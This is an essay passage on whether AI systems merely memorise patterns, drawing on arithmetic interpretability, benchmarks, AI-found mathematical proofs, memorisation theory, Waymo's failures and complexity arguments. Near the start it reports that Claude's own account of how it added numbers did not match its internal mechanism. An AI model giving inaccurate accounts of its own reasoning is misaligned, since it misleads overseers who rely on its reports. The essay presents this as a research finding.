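*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits and works like a table entry, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of how it works.

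The last-digit table is memorisation in a strict sense, but it needs only 100 entries and works for numbers of any size. The model also used the same entry in places that do not look like sums, such as when it had to give the year a journal volume appeared. A stored part that a model can combine with other parts in many settings is more than a template with gaps. In terms of the class problem from the previous section, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines stored parts.

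Combining a rough estimate with a last digit works less well as the numbers grow, because the two do not determine the middle digits of a long sum. These experiments looked only at answers that a model gives at once. A model that writes out its working can add column by column, and the software around it can send the sum to a calculator. Anthropic's research method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

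### Altered questions

Researchers can also test for stored patterns from outside, by changing a familiar question so that the stored answer becomes wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with eleven kinds of task in *Reasoning or Reciting?* In one, the model had to add in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89 as in base 10. In another, it had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the model had understood the changed rules.

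GPT-4, then the strongest model, did substantially worse under the unfamiliar rules across the tasks, though generally better than a system that didn't understand them would have. Its performance fell between that of a pure store of answers, which should have failed nearly every time, and that of a system that had fully separated the method of addition from the base, which should have lost little accuracy. This is what one would expect if GPT-4's skills were partly general and partly tied to the usual rules.

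Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) applied the idea to school arithmetic in a test called GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. This suggests that some models had seen the original questions in training. The difference was small for the best models, and GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Chance alone can move a score on 100 questions by a couple of points, and some of the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

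Accuracy fell further when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Subtracting every number that comes with a "but" works for many school problems, so these errors look very much like a template applied in the wrong place.

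The larger models of 2026 have become much better at working out how a change would affect a situation. *FlowBench* (2026) tests people and models with questions about how a scene would be arranged after something in it moved. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer to another, GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 89.5% and people 87.2%. On questions with a threshold, such as how many objects are near another, the scores were 85.6%, 80.6% and 71.3%, in the same order. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only rough.

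The people's mistakes are the most useful result for premise 1. They were right 84% of the time when the movement didn't change the answer, but only 68.5% of the time when it did, mostly because they had failed to update the scene. On questions about depth where the movement changed the answer, all their wrong answers had been correct before the movement. No one concludes from these mistakes that people can only recite. Falling back on the familiar case shows that a system relies on stored patterns some of the time, but it doesn't show what else the system can do.

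Even the best models still make odd mistakes on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple. They built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong. In one example, from Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model sees a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

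Either brittle templates or small random errors could cause that drop. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get five in a row right about 86% of the time. A lookup table would give the same answer every time a question was repeated, and fail only on the variants. The combined figure doesn't separate these two patterns of error. Kelly and colleagues also traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. Misreading the colour of a letter is an error of perception, whatever method the model uses afterwards. The exam is good evidence that the models are unreliable, but only weak evidence about how they find their answers.

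### Results that no one had published

In all these tests, nobody can be sure what the training data contained. Testing a model on a long-standing open problem largely avoids this difficulty, because specialists have looked for a solution and would probably know if one existed.

The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns, given the cost of each possible cable. Any method must look at every cable, so the ideal is linear time, meaning that twice as many cables take about twice as long. *Linear Time Algorithms Based on Multilevel Prefix Tree for Finding Shortest Path* (2007) reviews earlier progress towards this ideal. In 1994 Fredman and Willard reached linear time with a method that does more than compare costs with each other. In 1999 Chazelle found a method whose running time exceeds linear only by a factor that grows so slowly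 that it stays below five for any network that could exist. A randomised linear-time method was also known. Researchers still lacked a linear-time method that uses only comparisons and no randomness.

In November 2026 Khanna, Putterman and Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm. They credited the main ideas entirely to the model GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying.

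If no text contained this algorithm, the model could not have looked it up, because it had neither a stored copy nor a template that needed only new numbers. Reinforcement learning does not change this, because a model that found the algorithm during training would still have had to construct it then. It is very unlikely that the literature held an overlooked solution, since spanning trees are a textbook topic that experts in algorithms have worked on for decades. Models have found overlooked solutions to other problems. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had not known about.

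Some recent results contradict expectations in the literature. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. For about half a century, researchers conjectured that no method could solve it in much less than n² steps. In October 2026 Virginia Williams and Josh Alman posted a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, and a model from Anthropic had supplied the crucial idea. The method would save about one per cent of the steps for a list of a million numbers, so it has no practical use, but it disproves the conjecture. If the model could only repeat the prevailing view, its answer would have been that no such method exists.

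The day after Williams and Alman's paper, OpenAI released 372 such results from a single internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to this conjecture, even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of a large system of simple equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is, in general, as hard as the hardest puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) relays Moshkovitz's account of the proof. She had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, and she says the innovation is a new code, a redundant way of writing down information, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". When she first read the proof, she found that it used neither of the codes she would have expected from earlier work, and she called the construction bizarre.

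### The reply from search

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that the models combined known techniques through a long search, with a computer checking whether they had succeeded. Mathematics is unusually well suited to that approach because programs such as Lean can check formal proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a system can keep generating proofs until one passes.

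There is good evidence for the first half of this objection. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten problems, including one about sofic groups. A group is a kind of abstract system of symmetries, and it is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate its behaviour. Mathematicians had long suspected that some groups are not sofic, and the model proved it. Infostart's *Magyar matematikus munkáján alapszik az OpenAI tudományos áttörése* (2026) explains how much the proof builds on work by Gábor Kun, a mathematician in Budapest. In 2016 Kun showed that certain finite approximations break up into well-connected pieces, and he and Andreas Thom later showed what follows if there is only one such piece. The model found a new way to pair up the pieces to get a single one, so it could apply the second theorem after the first. It then picked a group that violates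 the second theorem's conclusion and therefore cannot be sofic.

A November proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones, also combined mostly old parts in a new way. A start-up called Physical Superintelligence ran an unreleased Anthropic model on the conjecture and had a full proof on the third day. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), the proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, and its key step is a new inequality that the model derived by pairing strings of zeros and ones using determinants.

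The second half of the objection, about search, explains less. Possible proofs multiply with every added step, just as possible programs do, so something has to steer the search towards the few that might work. Lean cannot do this alone, because it can reject a faulty step but does not suggest ideas such as pairing up strings with determinants. It also cannot check that it has been given the problem the user has in mind. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) notes that a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original conjecture.

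The amounts of computing used are also evidence against brute force. Some results took a huge effort. Aaronson mentions a system of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For the 372 results, though, he reports an average of about three hours of computing per solved problem. Willison (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, each of its ten August results cost under $2,000. The company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Aaronson reports about 4,000 attempts for the October release, so the model solved roughly one problem in ten. That is a high failure rate, but specialists had spent years on many of these problems.

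The steering comes from training. The model has read a vast number of proofs and practised on problems with checkable answers, so it has presumably stored a great deal about which moves tend to work. Yet it does not simply make the most common move. GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved a problem in number theory without translating it into probability, a step that work on the subject had relied on since a 1935 paper by Erdős. The model stayed with the older language of analysis and used a function that every student of prime numbers meets, though the experts' habits had led them away from it.

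The sceptic's account is now close to the guided search that Chollet himself proposed in 2024 to remedy what language models lacked. If the models now work this way, calling the result memorisation makes little sense.

### What is left of premise 1

The spanning-tree algorithm and the Unique Games proof are clear exceptions to the strong reading, and a few such exceptions are enough to refute it. They don't refute the more modest claim that models often reapply a stored pattern when they should work out the answer, as with Oliver's small kiwis. FlowBench found a similar tendency in people.

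The weak reading, that a model builds everything out of stored parts, fits all the evidence, including the mathematics, but does not support premise 3.

Chollet's position, that models generalise but only locally, is harder to judge. He could say that the new proofs are local because they stay within mathematics, where the models have had extensive training and a computer can check the work. In that case "local" generalisation includes results that specialists failed to reach for decades, and a system limited to it can be far more capable than he suggested in 2024. His objection is still strong outside mathematics, where examples may be scarce and the system often gets no feedback on whether its answer is right.

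## How much of the world a stock of patterns can cover

Chollet told Patel that no stock of patterns covers the world, because there are infinitely many possible tasks and the world changes every day. A later section discusses change. For now, we assume that the world is vast but fixed, so the same kinds of situation keep turning up at the same rates.

Even then, "cover" can mean including most kinds of situation or most of the cases that occur. If there were infinitely many kinds of situation, and the frequency of each kind fell as its rank to the power −1.5, the fourth most common kind would be an eighth as common as the first. The 100 most common kinds would make up about 92% of all cases, and the 10,000 most common would make up over 99%. A system that had stored those 10,000 would rarely meet anything else, even though 10,000 out of infinitely many is, as Chollet said, effectively none.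 Premise 2 therefore depends on what share of cases remains, how fast more data reduces that share, and how serious the errors on them would be.

### Why it pays to store single examples

The remaining cases form the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of all cases. Photographs of birds, for example, can show any of many species, close up, half hidden in leaves or far away in the sky. Most of these combinations are rare, but they account for a large part of any collection.

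Feldman's theorem about rare cases, the reason for devising the memorisation score, concerns a learner in such a world. There are N kinds of case, and the learner sees n examples drawn at random, each with its correct label. It does not know how common each kind is, and for many kinds it cannot work out the label from the other kinds. Some kinds will turn up exactly once in the training data. The learner can store the labels of these single examples or ignore them as possible flukes, which is what older statistical advice would suggest. The theorem puts a price on ignoring them:

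error on new data ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a kind picked at random. The chance that a kind with frequency α turns up exactly once in n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The fraction is therefore the average frequency of the kinds that turned up once. If the learner gets such a kind wrong, it will go on getting it wrong every time the kind comes back, and τ₁ is how often that happens.

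Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. Ignoring all 8,500 or so of these examples would affect 8% of new cases. If there are ten possible labels, a random guess is right a tenth of the time, so the extra error is about 7 percentage points. The best possible learner has an error of about 15%, and one that doesn't memorise these examples has an error of about 22%.

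Some examples that a learner sees only once are useful to store because they belong to kinds with a frequency of around one in n, where n is the number of training examples, and these kinds will probably come back. Others belong to kinds so rare that the learner will hardly ever meet them again. It would be better to store only the first sort, but the two look the same after one sighting, so the learner has to store both. The benefit of storing single examples disappears if the first sort does not exist. Feldman shows that when every kind is either common or extremely rare (about one in 2n²), ignoring all the single examples adds at most 1/n to the error, or 0.002% for 50,000 examples.

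In a long-tailed world, a learner that memorises more also does better on new cases, although people often treat memorisation and generalisation as opposites. It still gets 15% of new cases wrong, because storing examples doesn't help with kinds that never appeared in training.

### A test on photographs

The theorem describes an idealised learner. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether real networks behave the same way. Deleting one picture at a time and retraining would have taken millions of training runs, so they instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and gave each network a random 70% of the training pictures. They could then compare, for each picture, the networks that were trained on it with those that were not.

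About 32% of the ImageNet training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it slightly less, by about 2.6 points.

The stronger evidence comes from individual pairs of training and test pictures. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 888 test pictures, nearly 9% of the test set, on which accuracy depended noticeably on at least one memorised training picture. Of these, 774 depended on only one. When the researchers removed all the training pictures responsible, overall accuracy fell only from 76.06% to 73.52%, but accuracy on the 888 fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Nearly all of the overall loss came from those 888 pictures, as the theory predicts.

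The most strongly linked of these pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which had ended up in both halves of the collection by accident. But more than 80% of the links were weaker, and most of those were between different photographs of similar-looking things. Among handwritten digits, which vary much less than photographs, only 33 test pictures depended on a memorised example.

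### How much stays unseen

We can estimate how often a system will meet a kind of case it has never seen, even without a list of all the kinds, by counting the kinds that have turned up exactly once. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

Let pᵢ be the frequency of kind i. The next case will be of a new kind if it belongs to kind i and none of the n cases so far did, which has probability

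Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ,

summed over all kinds. Feldman gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once as Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Divide that by n and the result is almost the same sum, with an exponent of n − 1 in place of n. So the chance that the next case is new is about the number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of observations.

Suppose a system has recorded 1,000,000 cases, and 12,000 kinds appear in the record exactly once. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is about 12,000/1,000,000, or 1.2%. At 1,000 cases a day, about twelve would be of new kinds. The estimate also explains the 15% error in the Zipf example. Kinds that appeared only once made up 17% of the data, so about 17% of new cases belong to unseen kinds, and guessing among ten labels gets nine tenths of those wrong.

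How quickly more data reduces the unseen share depends on the shape of the tail. After n observations, the system has probably seen the kinds whose frequency is above about 1/n. If frequency again falls as rank to the power −1.5, these are roughly the n^(2/3) most common kinds. The share of all cases beyond rank k falls as k^(−1/2), so with k = n^(2/3), the unseen share falls as n^(−1/3). A thousand times as much data therefore cuts the unseen share only tenfold. A system with 1.2% of cases unseen after a million observations needs a billion to reach 0.12% and a trillion to reach 0.012%.

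If the exponent is −a, with a greater than 1, the unseen share shrinks with the amount of data, n, as n^(−(1 − 1/a)). A thousand times as much data cuts the unseen share by a factor of about 32 if a is 2, but only by about 3 if a is 1.2. Nobody has a single value of a for the world as a whole, so the calculation shows how strongly the unseen share depends on the tail of the distribution, but it doesn't estimate how much of life is new.

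The total number of new kinds a system encounters also keeps growing, in this example as n^(2/3). A thousandfold increase in use brings a hundred times as many new kinds, even though each additional case is less likely to be of a new kind. A successful product can therefore produce a growing number of odd failures while becoming more reliable.

These results hold only if the cases are independent draws from fixed frequencies, so the estimate fails if those frequencies change over time. The power law must also continue without end, because if the number of kinds is finite, a large enough record will eventually contain practically all of them. Finally, seeing a kind once must be enough to deal with it next time.

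The calculation also assumes that someone has already sorted the cases into kinds. Nearly every class problem is new if changing the numbers makes it a different kind, but very few are if all problems from the same template count as one kind. The unseen share therefore depends on both the world and how the learner divides it up, and a learner that divides it better needs far fewer observations.

### Covering combinations by storing their parts

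One way to divide up the world better is to store parts instead of whole cases. Suppose that a case consists of an object and an action, and that there are 1,000 of each, which makes a million possible pairs. If all the pairs are equally common and a learner watches a million cases, about 37% of the pairs will never have appeared, and a learner that stores pairs will have no entry for those. But each object and each action will have appeared about 1,000 times, so a learner that stores them separately will have plenty of examples of each, in 2,000 entries. Adding 1,000 places makes a billion combinations, of which a million observations can cover at most 0.1%, but it increases the number of parts to only 3,000.

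This works only if the parts have much the same effect in every combination. Slicing does similar things to bread and cheese, but knowing about slicing and about soup gives you little help in predicting what happens when you slice soup. The overlap question about the class of 30 was difficult for the same reason.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, proved that under certain conditions a learner can use even parts that it has seen only once. Their model resembles a pile of shopping receipts that list the items but give only the total price. Bread and milk are on many receipts, so a learner can work out what they cost. Truffles are on only one, along with bread and milk, so the learner can subtract the known prices to find the price of the truffles. If saffron is on another receipt with common items, the learner can also price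 a basket of truffles and saffron, which nobody has bought together. But if the only receipt with truffles is also the only one with saffron, the learner can work out only what the two cost together.

Zhou and colleagues assume that item frequencies follow a power law and that most receipts contain at most one rare item. Under these assumptions, a learner that memorises the data by fitting every receipt exactly recovers the prices of all the common items and most of the rare ones it has seen. Its error shrinks at the n^(−(1 − 1/a)) rate derived above, up to logarithmic factors. If a receipt's total is wrong, the price of a rare item seen only on that receipt will be wrong by about the same amount.

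The proof covers only linear models, where effects add up, so Zhou and colleagues also trained small neural networks to add three handwritten digits. In the hardest version, they took ten characters from other alphabets, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and used each exactly once in the training data. They then tested the networks on sums that contained two of these characters. Three networks that processed each picture separately before combining the results did fairly well, with losses (a measure of error) between 0.14 and 0.18. With strong weight decay, which kept them from memorising the training data, their losses rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A fourth network, which mixed the three pictures from its first layer on, had a loss of about 23 with or without weight decay.

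Memorising rare examples helped a great deal, but only in networks whose structure already matched the task. The test was also easier than it could have been, because it used new combinations of the same pictures of rare characters that the networks had trained on. The researchers add that memorised rare examples can do harm if they are mislabelled or happen to coincide with something irrelevant.

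Premise 2 counts only patterns that a system can reapply with little change. It is therefore true of any world with enough combinations, because no stock of whole cases can cover them all. But this makes it a much smaller problem for a system that combines stored parts, as the language models in the previous section do. The risks for such a system are parts it has never seen and combinations in which familiar parts behave differently.

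### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis are a good practical test of how much of the world stored patterns can cover, because their operators have one task, an enormous number of recorded miles and a public list of failures. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic signals at major junctions. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's cars stopped mid-journey across the city. Videos showed several standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

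Dark traffic signals were a familiar kind of case for the cars. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its software already treats one as a four-way stop, a junction where everyone halts and then takes turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requests confirmation from the company before a car proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the cars waiting for replies added to the jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Stanford CIS, which studies law and the internet, noticed in pictures of the scene that some of the taxis were blocking each other.

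A Good–Turing estimate based on ordinary days would have given little warning of this, because it assumes that cases arrive independently. Dark traffic signals usually come one at a time, and a car can then wait for a reply without causing much trouble. A power cut darkens hundreds of signals at once, and every car in the fleet responds in the same way. Each part of the situation was familiar, but the response that worked for each part alone did not work for all of them at once.

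Waymo suspended the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began to send the whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Every car gets such an update, whereas a human driver's experience stays with that driver. But Waymo's staff, rather than the cars, worked out what had gone wrong and what to change.

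### Repairs that did not hold

Other gaps have been harder to close. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars through a software update because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the federal road safety regulator opened a query in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, since most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

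Waymo's robotaxis had similar trouble with roadworks. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a recall in June 2026, after cars had driven into construction zones, and further incidents in November despite the corrections. Three taxis entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that the company then stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too.

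Eight days later Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered 4,488 vehicles, the entire driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy. The other concerns police hand signals and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view.

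School buses and roadworks are common, and Waymo's engineers had written updates for both, so the stock already included these kinds of case. A likely explanation for the trouble is that each kind has many rare variants. An update that handles a road closure marked by a row of cones and a flashing arrow may not handle one where a police car blocks two lanes. If so, a list of known kinds overstates coverage.

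### What the rare failures cost

Waymo's safety record is still very good. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

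These are the company's own calculations. The human figure includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars have had some of their worst trouble. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that, according to some critics, comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. It also cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that such totals can give too little weight to unusual cases and minor incidents.

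An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though the effect was smaller. The cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The study covered about 50 million miles and 64 crashes from 2021 to 2024, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. The cars' crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

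Waymo's cars have driven into roadworks, but they are still much safer than human drivers because most of the harm on the roads happens in ordinary situations. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions over the same distance, and its cars had 15. That difference alone accounts for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided. The cars do not get drunk, drowsy or distracted, so good coverage of common cases prevents many injuries. The rare failures have so far done less harm. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed freeway lanes, and the main result of the power cut was more congestion.

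However, a good average does not limit how much harm the rarest cases can do. If some kind of accident has never happened in 271.3 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in about 90 million miles, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. According to Infobae, Waymo added 50 million miles between its last two safety reports, so an accident at that rate would happen on average about once every two reports. The power cut also showed that many failures can happen at once. Axios warns that hundreds of stalled taxis could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire, when the same delay would do far more damage.

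In a fixed world, premise 2 is true but weaker than it sounds. Some situations always remain outside the stock, but their share can be small enough for a system to do better than people at the task overall. This is also easier in driving than in many other tasks, because a car that meets something strange can usually stop, and the company can have a person decide what to do. The rare case then does little harm, even though the system has not solved it.

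## Unpredictability and irreducible complexity

A system that has met every kind of case may still be unable to predict what will happen next, even in a world whose rules never change. Some critics of AI argue from this that machines can never match people. They may mean that the world is chaotic, that its processes can't be predicted without working through every step, or that nobody knows the odds. A process can have one of these problems without the others.

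### Chaos, irreducibility and unknown odds

A process is chaotic if small errors in measuring its present state grow until forecasts fail. A standard example is the logistic map, a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into the next number:

x → 4x(1 − x).

Starting from 0.3, the logistic map 4x(1 − x) gives 0.84, then about 0.54, then 0.99. Suppose someone measures the starting value as 0.300001 when it is 0.3. After ten steps the forecast is still good, at 0.0430 instead of 0.0434. After 20 steps the forecast is 0.03 and the true value is 0.94.

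The error doubles on average at each step. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, an error of one in a million grows to fill the whole range after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Forecasting step 100 would require a starting value correct to about 30 decimal places. Long-run frequencies are much easier to predict. From almost any starting point, about 20% of the values lie below 0.1, so a forecaster who cannot predict the value at step 1,000 can still estimate the probability that it will be below 0.1.

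Irreducible complexity, or computational irreducibility, means that no method finds the outcome of a process much faster than running or watching it. MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* adds that faster hardware saves time but doesn't provide a shortcut. The logistic map is chaotic but not irreducible, because it has a shortcut. If θ is the angle for which sin²θ equals the starting value, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so anyone who knows the starting value precisely enough can calculate step n without calculating the steps before it.

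Rule 30, a pattern of black and white cells, is a likely example of irreducibility with no measurement error. The colour of each new cell depends on the three nearest cells in the row above. The new cell is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the others is black. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that neither people nor AI can systematically jump ahead in processes like this. To find the colour of the middle cell in row one million, one would have to work through the rows. He bases this on his principle of computational equivalence, which treats practically all processes that are not obviously simple as equally sophisticated computations. The principle is a broad hypothesis that nobody has proved in general.

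Irreducible processes still have predictable aspects. Starting from one black cell, rule 30 spreads by at most one cell per row on each side, so cells further out are certainly white. According to MathWorld, Israeli and Goldenfeld found in 2004 that some irreducible patterns become predictable when viewed more coarsely. Wolfram calls such aspects pockets of reducibility, and says science mostly concentrates on them. To see whether a neural network could find them, he trained one on 32 million examples of a similar pattern. When he gave it the top half of a new pattern, it continued the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right.

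In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the odds or can measure them, from uncertainty, where they cannot. An insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire from records of many houses, but the founder of a company with an entirely new kind of product has no such records. John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, took up Knight's distinction in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. Under this kind of uncertainty, people may be unable even to list the possible outcomes. Before anyone had thought of a wheel, nobody could have put odds on its invention, even with better measurements or a faster computer. Simple rules can sometimes help people act when they don't know the odds.

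### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have built the most ambitious argument from complexity. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition, argue that AI as intelligent as people is impossible for mathematical reasons. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, lays out the book's reasoning roughly as follows:

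1. AI applies mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, using a model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No one can build a mathematical model that predicts a complex system well enough.
5. Therefore no one can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence.

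In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) identifies a companion argument about the environment. According to this argument, people cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, but a machine could do so only by modelling them adequately, and nobody can build such models.

A complex system, in the book's sense, has up to seven features, which Simon lists: its elements and boundaries change, its elements play different roles, several physical forces act together, a supply of energy keeps it from settling down, its behaviour depends on context, it is chaotic, and it is non-ergodic.

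In a non-ergodic process, the average over many cases is a poor guide to what happens to one case over time. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) illustrate this in *Why machines will still not rule the world* with a gamble from the economist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so a large group starting with £100 each would expect to average £265 after 20 rounds. But the typical player, with ten wins and ten losses, ends up with £35.

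They then argue that distribution shift is unavoidable in a non-ergodic world, so a machine-learning system's good results in training don't guarantee good performance later. Peters' gamble doesn't support that step, because its odds never change, so a system can learn everything there is to learn about the next round by observing enough earlier ones. They acknowledge that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems. A change in the process itself would make past data misleading, but a process can be non-ergodic without such a change.

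Premise 4 is the most controversial part of the argument about the brain. Rapaport objects that lacking a method now is different from proving that none can exist. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but the book offers no comparable proof about complex systems. It argues from the limits of known methods and cites physicists such as Richard Feynman against the prospect of a mathematical revolution.

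Another common objection is that the brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody can obtain the equations and exact state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the environment that affects them. They don't claim that the brain would be uncomputable if we had this information.

This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to copy a particular brain, but Simon points out that a machine might reach human intelligence without reproducing any one person's brain. In the same way, a model can behave as hurricanes generally do without matching any real one, though it has to match a particular hurricane closely to predict when that hurricane will reach land. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are asking for a perfect copy. They say mathematics cannot capture even what a parrot does when it solves a new problem without trial and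 error.

### Whether people escape the same limits

One objection to the argument about the environment is that people cannot predict complex systems either. Simon asks in what sense anyone copes with a hurricane or a stock market crash. If using flawed forecasts counts as coping, a machine can cope too, and if coping takes more than that, people don't cope. Rapaport likewise argues that people always act on partial models, and that a model of everything would be too unwieldy to use.

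Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. In their view, people do not cope by computing with a model, so they can cope without a good one.

That reply protects people from the objection, but it also weakens the argument against machines. If a brain can respond well to a storm without an adequate model of it, the lack of such a model no longer shows that a machine must fail. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show separately that brains have an ability no computer could have. They also make the testable prediction that machines will not cope with sequences of tokens missing from their training material. The linear-time spanning-tree algorithm and the other new mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against it.

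### Acting well without a long forecast

An agent can often do well in a system that it cannot predict far ahead. Suppose someone wants to keep the logistic map near 0.75, a value the rule leaves unchanged. Any small deviation from 0.75 doubles at each step, so without correction the number soon moves far from it. But if the person can measure the number to within 0.001 and nudge it before each step, each nudge brings it within 0.001 of 0.75, and it is still within about 0.002 when the next nudge comes.

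This can continue indefinitely, although a forecast from the same measurement would be useless after about ten steps. The timing of corrections matters because the deviation could reach about 0.03 if they came only every five steps. A driver steers using the same kind of feedback and doesn't need to predict the traffic an hour ahead.

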